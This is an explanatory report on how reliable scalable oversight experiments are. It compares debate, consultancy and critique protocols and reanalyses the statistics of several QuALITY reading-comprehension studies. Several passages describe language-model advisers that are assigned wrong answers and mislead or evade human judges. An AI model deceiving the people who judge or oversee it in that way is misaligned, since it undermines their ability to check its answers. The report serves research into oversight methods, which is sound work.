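# How Reliable Are Scalable Oversight Experiments? Statistics and Replication

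## What a protocol comparison measures and where its uncertainty comes from

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers train today's language models partly by having people score their outputs and pushing the models toward outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training teaches models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

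The proposed remedies are protocols, which are fixed procedures in which a judge supervises a stronger model or receives help from one. The judge is the person or weaker model that gives the final verdict. The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018.

To test whether a protocol works, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who can't reliably answer them alone. Some experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a source text that the debaters can read. Others show everyone the same problem but use a weaker model as the judge. Researchers then rank the protocols by how often the judge answers correctly under each. How reliable the ranking is depends on what the experimenters varied, what they held fixed, and whether their error bars reflect that distinction.

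### The protocols, on one question

Many debate experiments use QuALITY, a dataset of hard questions about long stories. One question asks why nobody in a small town knows who Haron Gorka is. The correct answer, A, is that he is an interstellar visitor. Answer B is that he is using a fake name while in town. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when a human judge tried to answer this question with one adviser.

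In the judge-alone baseline, which papers also call "naive" or "QA without article", the judge has no adviser and sees only the question and the two answers. At least in a dataset full of science fiction, neither answer looks more plausible than the other, so the judge's accuracy is close to chance.

Assigned consultancy adds one adviser, who has read the story and argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. In the printed transcript, the adviser, a language model, was assigned answer B. It quoted a post office clerk and the police, none of whom had heard of Gorka. The judge reasonably asked whether he could be using an alias because he is an interstellar visitor. The adviser replied that nothing in the text suggested the townspeople knew about any such visitor, which didn't quite answer the question. The story does contain a line about touring every habitable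 star system from a home near Canopus, but an adviser arguing for B has no reason to quote it. The judge settled on B with 55% confidence. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which an expert argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths.

In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. A model that had read the story properly would choose A, and the judge would probably agree. But when the adviser chooses a wrong answer, nobody argues against it.

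In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before the judge. If the judge had seen a debate about Gorka, the other debater could have quoted the line about Canopus, which would have made B hard to defend. Lying should be harder than exposing a lie, but this isn't always the case. Another transcript from Khan and colleagues concerns what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. The correct answer is that he is looking for a source of protein, and the wrong answer is that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. Two characters explain their business in alternating lines of dialogue. The honest debater quoted the right line in all three rounds but never included the neighbouring text that shows who is speaking, and the judge picked the wrong answer, again at 55%.

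In critique, models are not assigned sides to argue. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In proposer-critic debate, the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model gives an answer and a second tells the judge whether it agrees. With Gorka, the proposer would probably offer the interstellar visitor and the critic would probably agree. The judge marks this single answer right or wrong instead of choosing between two answers as in a debate, so a judge who approves everything will score well whenever the proposer is good.

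### What a ranking claims

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. For assigned consultancy Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the adviser on each side, and average:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the adviser argues for the right answer + accuracy when it argues for the wrong one)

If judges are right 90% of the time with an honest adviser and 60% of the time with a dishonest one, the protocol scores 75%, the average of the two. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, however capable the adviser was. Under open consultancy, the same judge would score whatever the adviser scores alone. The two kinds of consultancy are therefore very different baselines, and a ranking that only mentions "consultancy" doesn't make clear which baseline it used.

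A ranking of protocols usually leaves out conditions it depends on. "Debate ranks above assigned consultancy" means that judge accuracy was higher under debate with certain questions, judges, models and prompts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes one such condition in its summary of the earlier experiments: judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had the wrong answer half the time. Other rankings count wins across conditions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a new protocol outperforms debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The conditions reuse the same judges and the same pairs of advisers, so they are not twelve independent tests. If one of those judges happens to suit the new protocol, several of the ten wins come from that judge's fit with the protocol.

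As an alternative to judge accuracy, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more reward the stronger model earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A larger limitation of all these scores is that people want oversight protocols for training models, while most experiments only prompt finished models to play the roles. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that their accuracies are a proxy, and that training with the same protocols may turn out differently.

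### Seven things that could have been otherwise

Suppose a team finds that debate scores ten points higher than consultancy. The gap would have been different if they had run the experiment on another day, with slightly different choices. Seven factors could have changed it.

1. Questions. Some suit debate, because one short quotation settles them. Others turn on the mood of a whole story. A different hundred questions would contain a different mix.
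2. Judges. People differ in skill and habits, and so do judge models. A judge who distrusts everyone will treat a lone adviser differently from a trusting one.
3. Sampled transcripts. Language models produce different text each time. A second debate about Paul in Tangier might have included the telling line. The paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of one model can land further apart than the published scores of two rival models.
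4. Prompts. Somebody wrote the instructions to debaters, advisers and judges, and could have written them another way.
5. Model pairings. A pairing is the particular stronger model and weaker judge used together. The distance between the two, and their family quirks, may decide whether the help helps.
6. Training seeds. If the experiment trains a debater or a judge, the random starting state affects where training ends up. Experiments that only prompt finished models don't have this source.
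7. Datasets. Story comprehension, mathematics and code ask for different kinds of help.

A simple additive model keeps track of these. Take one question and compare debate with assigned consultancy. Score the gap as +1 if the judge is right only after the debate, −1 if the judge is right only after the consultancy, and 0 if the two verdicts are both right or both wrong. Then

gap = δ + q + t + j + p + m + s + d

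where δ (delta) is the average gap over everything that the team might have used, which is what a general claim is about. Each remaining letter stands for a push away from δ, due to this question (q), these transcripts (t), this judge (j), this prompt (p), this model pairing (m), this seed (s) and this dataset (d). Anything that makes both protocols easier by the same amount cancels. A judge who is better at everything contributes nothing to j; a judge who is unusually good at following debates does.

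If the pushes are independent, the variance of the average gap is a sum:

Var(average gap) = V(q)/n(q) + V(t)/n(t) + V(j)/n(j) + V(p)/n(p) + V(m)/n(m) + V(s)/n(s) + V(d)/n(d)

V is the variance of each term, and n is the number of different questions, transcripts, judges and so on that the experiment used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a fuller version for evaluations in general, which adds terms for combinations of these factors, since a particular judge may do worse on a particular type of question.

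The usual error bar is computed from the scatter of the gaps across questions. It includes the q term, and also the t term if every question has its own transcripts, since chance differences between transcripts add to the same scatter. In an experiment with one judge model, one prompt and one pairing, it includes nothing else, because the prompt shifts the gap in the same direction on every question and so adds no scatter. The terms it misses have an n of 1, so averaging doesn't reduce them.

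Suppose, for illustration, that with 128 questions the question and transcript terms give a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 4 points, and that the true gap varies with a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts and 5 points across pairings. The reported 95% error bar is 1.96 × 4, or about ±8 points. For a claim about prompts and pairings in general, it should be 1.96 × √(16 + 9 + 25), or about ±14. Collecting ten times as many questions makes the reported bar more misleading, because it shrinks to ±2.5 while the correct one only falls to about ±12. The reported interval then contains the general gap roughly a third of the time instead of 95%. The assumed spreads are not unreasonably large. Elasky and colleagues found gains from debate on three of five pairings and none on the other two, and for one pairing a change of prompt reduced the gain from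 14 points to 7 on their scale.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals based on one judge model and one prompt were reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

The opposite shortcut is to rerun the same questions several times and report the spread between runs. This measures transcript noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would show no spread, but a new set of 100 questions would still shift each score by about five points, so the two-point lead is very little evidence that the second model is better.

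Researchers can't know in advance which source of variance will be largest. In Messing's breakdown of a safety benchmark that uses model judges, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than half a percent. On a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, differences between questions within subjects accounted for 72%, and the prompt terms together for 2.7%. The 2.7% excludes a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, so many of the models' answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. One faulty prompt can therefore account for most of the variance, and a debate experiment uses several prompts for each protocol.

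### "For these models and prompts" and "in general"

A narrow error bar can still be correct for a narrow question. Someone who plans to use exactly this judge, this debater and these prompts doesn't need to know how the gap varies across other pairings. They can drop the p and m terms because their effects are part of what that person wants to measure.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes this distinction for questions in ordinary benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. The same distinction applies to every other term in the model. A team with hundreds of questions but only one pairing might reasonably generalise over questions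 and hold the pairing fixed.

An error bar calculated for a narrow claim doesn't capture the uncertainty in a broader one. "Debate helped this judge on these stories by 10 points, give or take 8" is a fine result, but "debate helps weak judges" needs several judges, prompts and datasets, and the number of those is the sample size for the broader claim. An experiment with three pairings has a sample of three for any claim about pairings, even if it used a million transcripts.

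### The arithmetic

Judge accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) for accuracy p on n independent questions. At 75% accuracy on 128 questions, the number that Kenton and colleagues drew for each task, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/128), or 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% interval, about ±7.5 points. At this sample size, a result of 75% for one protocol and 70% for another is weak evidence that the first is better.

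Comparing two protocols on the same questions buys back a good deal of precision, because hard questions tend to be hard under both and their difficulty cancels. Here is an invented case with 128 questions:

| | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 76 | 20 |
| Wrong after debate | 7 | 25 |

Debate scores 96 out of 128 (75%) and consultancy 83 (65%), a gap of 10 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval from −1 to +21, which includes zero. Pairing the scores by question reduces the standard error to 4.0 points and gives an interval from about +2 to +18, which excludes zero. Only the 27 questions where the verdicts differ show which protocol did better. They split 20 to 7 in favor of debate, and a fair coin would split 27 tosses at least that unevenly only about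 2% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired comparison wherever two models answer the same questions, and calls the resulting reduction in variance free. The reduction may be larger than the paper's worked example suggests. In that example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, the correlation between them is 0.5, and Miller puts the reduction at a third. This report's recalculation from those inputs gives a half, because the unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, the covariance is 1/24, and the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. The number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference then falls from Miller's 969 to about 727. A reduction of around half also agrees with what Wang measured across many benchmarks.

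Sampling several transcripts per question also helps. In another of Miller's examples, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Beyond that, most of the remaining variance comes from differences between questions, so further sampling does little. On a coding test of 164 questions, Wang reports that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. These are ordinary benchmarks without a judge, so debate experiments may gain less.

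Everything so far assumes independent judgements. Clustering breaks that assumption: several judgements share a question, a story or a judge. Five questions about one confusing story are not five separate pieces of evidence. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of judgements per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two judgements from the same cluster are (0 for no more alike than any other two, 1 for identical). Take 150 judgements, five on each of 30 stories, with an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 150 judgements carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and an accuracy of 75% goes from ±6.9 points to ±9.3.

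Even a tiny ICC inflates the variance substantially when clusters are large. With 47 verdicts per judge and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 3.3. On a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems in ten languages each, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies an ICC of 0.28 for clusters of ten and means that the 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones (this report's calculation). On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the ratio of standard errors was above 3. When protocols are paired, the relevant ICC is that of the gaps between protocols. A story that is confusing under both protocols doesn't raise this ICC, but a story that suits debate does, because it shifts the gaps for its questions in the same direction.

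The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference a study would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. That probability is the study's power. With separate judgements for each protocol and a 5% significance level, the number needed per protocol is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. Michael and colleagues reported 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy with human debaters. Finding a true difference of that size takes 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192)/0.01, or about 256 judgements per arm. Clustering multiplies the bill: a design effect of 1.8 makes it about 460. Small gaps are brutally expensive, and 84% against 79% would take more than 940 per arm.

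Low power makes studies miss real differences and overestimate the ones they detect. Suppose a study has 100 judgements per arm and the true accuracies are 84% and 74%. It has about a 42% chance of a significant result. But significance at that sample size requires an observed gap of roughly 11 points, so the study can detect the true 10-point gap only by overestimating it. If small studies are published mostly when their results are significant, the published gaps will be too big, and replications will look like failures even when the protocols were ranked correctly.

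The last tool corrects for running many tests at once. Four protocols make six pairs, and testing every pair with each of four judges makes 24 tests. If the protocols were all equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A family is a set of tests for which the analyst controls the overall risk of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so to keep the overall risk for five tests at 5%, each test needs p below 0.01. For the same five tests, Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

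| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Passes Bonferroni | Holm threshold | Passes Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.0100 | yes |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | no | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | no | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | no | 0.0250 | no |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | no | 0.0500 | no |

Without any correction, four of these five invented results would count as findings. Holm keeps three and Bonferroni keeps one. Both limit the chance of any false positive across the family of tests to 5%, and neither needs the tests to be independent, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni beyond its simplicity. Both results depend on which tests the analyst groups into a family. Treating each table as its own family gives a less strict threshold than pooling the whole paper, so it helps to choose the family before seeing the p-values.

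Corrections for multiple comparisons can't account for tests that go unreported. A team that tries five prompts for its favourite protocol and reports only the best has also made multiple comparisons. Messing gives the expected inflation as the average maximum of that many standard normal draws, times the standard deviation of the noise. For five prompts whose results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the favourite's score is inflated by about 3.5 points on average, even if nobody on the team felt they were cheating.

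### Two kinds of replication

A direct replication repeats a study with the original materials and procedure as far as possible. For example, it could rerun the QuALITY questions with the same models and prompts but new transcripts. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different materials, models or tasks. For example, it could test whether debate still beats assigned consultancy on mathematics problems with another company's models.

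In the additive model, a direct replication draws new values of t, and of j if the judges are new people, and keeps the other terms fixed. It can expose a lucky draw of transcripts or judges, but not a lucky prompt, because it reuses the prompt. Similarly, if two studies share all their questions, anything odd about those questions affects both. A conceptual replication draws new values of nearly every term, so a success counts for more, but a failure is harder to interpret. The original gap may have been noise, or it may be real for hidden stories and absent for algebra. Only a direct replication, or a study that changes one term at a time, can distinguish these explanations.

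## Experiments with human judges on reading comprehension

In four experiments between 2022 and 2024, human judges used written arguments to answer QuALITY questions. In the first two, the arguments didn't help. In the other two, judges did about ten points better with debate than with assigned consultancy. Samuel Bowman of New York University is an author of all four papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. None of the four directly replicates another. The time limits, judges, debaters and baseline changed across the experiments, so it takes some work to tell which change mattered.

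### Two null results

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, a writer argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three supporting quotations from the story. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, or 1,472 questions with an argument on each side. Three judges evaluated each question, drawn from 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story open.

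Some judges had only the story, some also had the quotations that supported each answer, and some had the arguments as well. Accuracy depended a little on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer:

| The wrong answer had attracted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
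| careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, the quotations helped and adding the arguments removed part of that gain. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, but the sample was large. If every published question went through all three conditions, each condition has about 4,400 judgements, and the standard error of a gap between two conditions is about 1 point, or perhaps 1.5 with some clustering (this report's calculation). That precision makes a five-point benefit from the arguments very unlikely in this setting. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations had scored significantly higher than those who didn't. Scores did not differ significantly between workers who said they read the arguments and those who didn't, and nearly a quarter of the workers had stopped trusting the arguments.

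One objection is that this was hardly a debate, because neither writer saw the other's argument and so neither could expose a lie in it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments by ten writers. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and raised the time limit to five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain. One payment scheme rewarded abstaining when they were less than 60% sure, and a stricter one when they were less than 75% sure.

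Excluding abstentions, final judgements under the lenient scheme were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the strict scheme both figures were 83% (this report's calculation from the published percentages). The difference wasn't significant. This null result is weaker than the first. The published test's degrees of freedom imply that it included only 13 judges, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction. However, it compares each judge with themselves, so it doesn't treat one person's many verdicts as independent evidence.

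Parrish and colleagues also read a sample of the arguments and noticed two kinds of question. For some, one answer was plainly false and the writer defending it had to mislead. For others, such as questions about a story's mood, both sides had a fair case. They suspected that the second kind made reading comprehension a particularly difficult setting for testing debate.

### Ten points at p = 0.04

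Michael and colleagues changed nearly every part of the earlier design. They recruited 19 people, each of whom both debated and judged: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. Judges could no longer open the story and saw only what the debaters wrote. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. A lone consultant had twice those limits. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

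| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately answers "50–50" scores −1. Human debate is the only condition in which the judges' average score was higher than that.

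Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so much less often. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, apparently because its deception was easy to spot.

The headline comparison is between human debate and human consultancy, with a reported p of 0.04. The exact counts follow from the paper's analysis of mistakes. The percentages for debates are all multiples of 1/24 and those for consultancies are all multiples of 1/25, so judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong. That leaves 130 right out of 154 and 71 right out of 96. From those counts, this report recalculates:

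pooled accuracy = 201/250 = 0.804

standard error = √(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 0.0516

z = (0.844 − 0.740)/0.0516 = 2.03, so p = 0.043

This matches the published figure, but under other defensible calculations the result is not significant at the 0.05 level. With a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers, p is about 0.06. The ordinary 95% interval for the gap, which doesn't pool the two accuracies, runs from just below zero to +21 points. If one of the correct debate verdicts had been wrong, p would have been 0.059 even without the correction.

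The best estimate of the gap is still about ten points, and p-values of 0.043 and 0.059 are nearly the same strength of evidence. But a replication with these sample sizes would have only a 46% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. The true gap would have to be about 15 points for that chance to reach 80%.

The null result for GPT-4 is no firmer. The gap was −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +10, which includes the gap seen with humans. Michael and colleagues also report evidence that debate improves with more skilled debaters while consultancy gets worse. Testing this requires comparing the two gaps, +10 with humans and −2 with GPT-4. They differ by about 12.5 points, with a standard error of 8.3, so p is about 0.13 (this report's calculation). The idea is plausible, and how poorly GPT-4 lied supports it, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it.

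Judges reached a decision faster in human debates, which took 2.7 rounds, than in human consultancies, which took 4.0. This result gets less attention but is more robust, since it would take a design effect of about 6.5 to make the difference non-significant. Deciding faster wasn't always good for the judges, since in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

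### Are the sessions independent?

The calculation above assumes that the 250 sessions are independent. Michael and colleagues say in a footnote that this isn't strictly true. They drew several questions from each story, ran some questions more than once, and had different mixes of people in different conditions.

Dependence between sessions would lower z from 2.03 to 1.96 if it produced a design effect of (2.03/1.96)², or 1.07. With about 2.5 sessions per story within each condition, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 would be enough. Some of the effect would cancel if both conditions used the same stories, but 0.05 is a very small correlation.

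The first of two robustness checks in the paper's appendix tests whether verdicts about the same story resemble each other. If they did, the variance of verdicts within a story would be lower than the variance overall. For human debate it was higher (0.15 against 0.13), and for human consultancy slightly lower (0.19 against 0.20). The researchers conclude that there is no clear evidence that the story determines the outcome. That conclusion is fair, but the check can't detect the amount of clustering that matters here. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 would reduce the variance by only 5%, from 0.20 to 0.19, which matches the consultancy figures. With two or three sessions per story, that difference could just as well be noise.

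The second check is better. It is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives every judge a personal level of skill:

log-odds of a correct verdict = overall level + effect of the condition + the judge's general skill + the judge's skill in that condition

After this adjustment, human consultancy is still worse than human debate (p = 0.0487). The coefficients correspond to an accuracy of about 86% for a typical judge in debate and 75% in consultancy.

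The adjustment was needed because judges differed a lot in accuracy. Two of them judged a combined 36 human debates and got every one right. Without those 36, the accuracy of human debate falls from 84% to 80%. This shows how much a protocol's score can gain from who happens to judge it, though it would be unfair to discard the best judges after seeing their scores.

The model has no terms for stories, questions or debaters, though, and at p = 0.0487 even a 2% increase in the variance would raise p above 0.05. It also can't adjust for when the sessions took place. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team only devised the consultancy baseline in June, so it collected all the consultancies in the later months. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the participants were experienced at debates but still learning how to interrogate a consultant. Practice may therefore explain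 some of the ten-point difference. The bias could also run the other way, since the earliest debates had the least experienced debaters. Running both protocols in random order from the first day would have avoided this problem.

### "A de-facto negative result"

In a sharp online exchange about the paper, one reader called it "a de-facto negative result" and said its authors would have called any result promising. The reader pointed to the wide error bars and noted that the experiment had four conditions but reported a significant accuracy difference for only one pair, at p = 0.04.

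Someone else answered the charge of spin by pointing out that some of the same researchers had already published two papers with "does not help" and "doesn't help" in the titles. This is a good answer, because people who hide null results don't usually put them in the title.

Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that he did see the result as positive and would have said so in the paper if he didn't. He said the primary comparison was between human debate and human consultancy, because the team expected the results of those two protocols to diverge as debaters got stronger. They hadn't corrected for multiple tests. He wished they had more data, but each human debate took around two person-hours, on top of training and supervising the participants. He also argued that the experiment was a hard test for debate, because the debaters' only advantage was access to a story that takes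 about half an hour to read, and a persistent judge can learn a lot by questioning a consultant.

Michael is right about the multiple tests if the team really did choose this comparison beforehand, because a single primary comparison needs no correction. Treating all six pairs of conditions as one family would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.008, and the p-value is far above that. However, readers have to take the choice on trust, and the team can't have made it before introducing the consultancy baseline four months into data collection.

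The time each debate takes explains much of why the sample is small. At two person-hours each, 154 debates took about 300 hours. The 256 per protocol calculated earlier would take more than 500 hours for the debates alone, and about 920 with a design effect of 1.8.

It is still wrong to call this result "negative", because an interval from zero to +21 points is not evidence that debate has no advantage. The interval makes a large disadvantage very unlikely and is consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of 20 points. The reader had a stronger case about the abstract, which says that debate performs "significantly better" without giving an interval.

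Another co-author added that the perfect record on 36 debates was Michael's and their own, and took this as a sign that more careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy with debate. That may be right, but it also means that the two best judges had designed the experiment.

### Many judgements of few questions

Khan and colleagues avoided the cost of human debaters by using GPT-4-Turbo instead. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments and a second model selected the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with the others and how clearly they explained their verdicts. They didn't use the correct answers to select judges, because real overseers wouldn't have them. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, each about a different story. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and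 78% with assigned consultancy.

Debate and consultancy each had an interactive and a static version. In the interactive versions, the human judge could ask questions between rounds. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript, and for static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant the questions. Debate beat consultancy with p = 0.001 for the static versions and p = 0.048 for the interactive ones. Both results remain significant after Holm's correction for two tests, though the interactive one only barely does.

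The p-value of 0.001 is less persuasive than it looks because it comes from the comparison with the weaker baseline. Judges in that baseline can't question the consultant themselves, so they depend on the questions GPT-4-Turbo asked. Only the interactive comparison resembles Michael and colleagues' experiment, and its p-value is again just under 0.05.

The design handles several sources of variation well. It used a Latin square, which rotates questions and protocols across judges, so no judge always got one protocol on the easy questions. Every judgement also had a freshly generated transcript. The weak point is the number of questions. The 953 judgements were spread over 47 questions and four protocols, so about five judges answered each question under each protocol, and those five judgements may not be independent.

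Where Khan and colleagues report the two p-values, they don't name the test or mention adjusting for repeated questions. The values are roughly what a simple test that treats judgements as independent would give. With about 238 judgements per protocol, that test would give p = 0.001 for a gap of 11.5 points and p = 0.048 for a gap of 6.5 points. Those gaps average 9 points, close to the reported 10. But a test that allowed for moderate clustering would fit the reported accuracies about as well, so this doesn't show which kind of test they used.

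Suppose that they did treat the judgements as independent. The correction then depends on the ICC for verdicts on the same question, and on the correlation r between a question's difficulty under debate and its difficulty under consultancy. The higher r is, the more of the clustering cancels out of the gap. With m judgements per question under each protocol, and questions that vary equally under both,

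design effect for the gap = 1 + (m × (1 − r) − 1) × ICC

When r is 0 this is the formula for clustering given earlier. With m = 5, the design effect exceeds 1 unless r is above 0.8. Dividing each z-value by the square root of the design effect gives the following p-values (this report's calculation):

| ICC | r | Design effect | Interactive p | Static p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
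| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.083 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The p-value for the interactive result rises above 0.05 in every row with any clustering. The p-value for the static result stays below 0.05 in every row, and with r = 0 the ICC would have to be about 0.45 to push it above. Judges are a second source of clustering, because each made about 11 judgements under each protocol. Their accuracy varied much more in consultancy than in debate, so differences in skill don't fully cancel either. Anyone could use the released data to fit one model with effects for both questions and judges, which would replace these guesses with an estimate.

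The batches that Khan and colleagues ran while refining their setup are better evidence than either p-value. Before the final test, they collected 2,362 judgements in seven batches, changing the debater model, the prompts, the word limits and the way of selecting arguments. One batch had no consultancies. In the other six, and in the final test, debate beat consultancy every time, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. If the protocols were equally good, all seven comparisons would favour the same one about once in 64 tries. The batches share judges and a dataset, so they aren't fully independent. But each used new questions and most changed the prompt or the model, which a single large test holds fixed.

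The judge-alone baseline of 60% is less precise than its sample size suggests. It comes from 480 judgements on just 24 questions, none of which were in the final test. Twenty people guessing at the same question without the story will tend to guess alike, since one answer usually sounds more natural. With an ICC of 0.3, the 480 judgements carry about as much information as 72 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±4 points to ±11. The 28-point gap between debate and guessing is still much larger than that margin. The gap between debate and consultancy is much smaller, so its error bars matter more.

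### Why the later studies found an effect

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, so debaters always had to worry about another reply. The judges could also ask questions, and they couldn't read the story.

The second explanation fits the evidence poorly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could ask questions during a debate were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. Questions may help in other settings, but debate can beat consultancy without them.

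The evidence on debate length is indirect and not encouraging either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares a model trained for two-turn debates with one trained for single-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate with both. The single-turn model never faced a reply, so this counts against the idea that the prospect of a reply keeps model debaters honest. Human debaters may behave differently.

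Hiding the story is the most plausible of the three explanations. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the text themselves, for five minutes in the two-turn study, and were right 62% to 70% of the time with only the text. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't look anything up, so they had to use what the debaters provided. In 91% of debates, their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

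A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone, and both conditions included quotations for each answer. Their baseline therefore already contained the most useful part of a debate, which is evidence chosen by two opposing sides. They found that the arguments added nothing to that evidence. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues compared arguments from two sides with arguments from one. Both findings would hold if debate works mainly by showing the judge the decisive quotation.

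Several details support this reading. In Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes, 52% of wrong verdicts in consultancy involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74%. Of the judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. A language model judge also did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, as Parrish and colleagues found with people.

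Two other differences probably matter less. Parrish and colleagues paid writers a bonus of 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for a right one, which might have made the arguments for wrong answers unusually persuasive. But when they rated the quality of arguments from the two-turn study, those for right answers scored slightly higher, 7.5 against 7.2 out of 10. The later studies also filtered their questions differently. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had called unambiguous, which should remove many of the arguable questions about mood.

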